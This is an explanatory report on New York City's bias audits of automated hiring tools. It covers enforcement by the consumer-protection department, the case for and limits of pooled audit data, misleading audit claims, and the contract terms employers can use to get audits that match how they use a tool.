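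Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, took over the department in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early action on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asked about them. Law firms that sell compliance advice tend to stress the risk of enforcement, but the department's larger budget makes this warning more credible than earlier ones.

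New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May would create an AI office with its own complaint portal. None of these steps changes what an audit must contain. Better enforcement could produce many more audits, but they might all still use pooled data and the median as the cut-off.

### The case for shared data and narrow tests

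Auditors and providers have a reasonable defence of shared data. An employer that has never used a tool has no records of its own, and this is the first example in the city's rules of when other employers' data is acceptable. Without shared data, the first applicants would face a tool that nobody had tested on real people. Pooling also helps with small groups. An employer with 300 applicants may have only five or six who are Native American, too few for a meaningful ratio, while a provider's combined records may contain thousands.

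This defence is strongest in an employer's first year as a customer. After that, the employer has its own records, which makes it harder to justify mixing them into a much larger pool. The auditor can report both the pooled figures and the employer's own.

Defenders can also argue, often correctly, that a narrow test is better than none. An employer learns something important from a low impact ratio, even if the test covered only race and sex. Publication also has value. Outsiders could discover the random scores and the repeated results only because employers had to post their audits.

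The argument fails when people mistake a narrow test for a broad one. Gerchick and colleagues found a dashboard that marked every result green, or "clear", although the audit used only test data. One provider wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but its public report omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published case of it failing a tool. An employer that relies on such a verdict may ask fewer questions than it would have with no audit.

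### What a deployer can demand in a contract

The contract between the employer and the provider largely determines what the auditor can do. DLA Piper warns employers not to assume that an audit supplied by the provider complies with the law. JD Supra's *AI-Assisted Hiring in 2026* says large employers can easily get an audit but have difficulty getting one that matches how they use the tool. Employers should ask for a matching audit before signing, while the provider still wants the sale.

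The most important contract term is a requirement to audit the deployer's own data at the score cut-offs it uses. The contract should require the provider to give the auditor the score, date, model version and outcome for each of the deployer's applicants, including anyone a filter removed before scoring. Confidentiality clauses, which obstructed some auditors in New York, should allow this disclosure. The auditor can then calculate selection rates at the deployer's current cut-offs, and at a few others in case the deployer changes them.

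A new customer can start with shared data and set a date or a number of applicants at which it will switch to its own data. If a screener passes 50% of one group and 40% of another, an auditor needs about 390 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. A large retailer may reach that number within weeks, but a small firm may never reach it and will have to combine data from several years or rely more on perturbation tests.

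The deployer should also ask for separate results for each job, because a single figure for all jobs would hide a fault like the night-shift cut-off. If some jobs have too few applicants for a firm conclusion, the auditor can add a stratified test, which combines the differences found within each job.

The auditor should choose the tests. The provider can explain the product and suggest what to examine, but should not be able to veto tests. To guard against selective reporting, the contract can require the auditor to write down the test plan before seeing any results, explain later changes and report every test to the deployer. It can also allow the auditor to test the live product without warning.

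Raw counts are easy to supply, and readers can use them to check whether chance could explain a gap, which they cannot do with an impact ratio alone. The counts should include applicants of unknown race or sex and show how many of them passed, so that readers can calculate the range in which the true ratio lies.

A contract can also state what happens after a bad result, which the New York law does not. It could let the deployer stop using the tool for the affected job without paying a penalty, and require the provider to help find the cause within a fixed period.

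Finally, a provider that releases a new version every month could change its screener a dozen times between annual audits, so the contract should require notice of any change to the model, its instructions, its training data or its default settings. Records of real decisions take time to build up, so a full audit after every change would be impractical. The auditor can instead keep a fixed set of paired résumés, run them through the old and new versions before the switch, and examine the first few hundred real decisions afterwards. A deployer that changes its own cut-off can ask for the same check, because that also changes the system.
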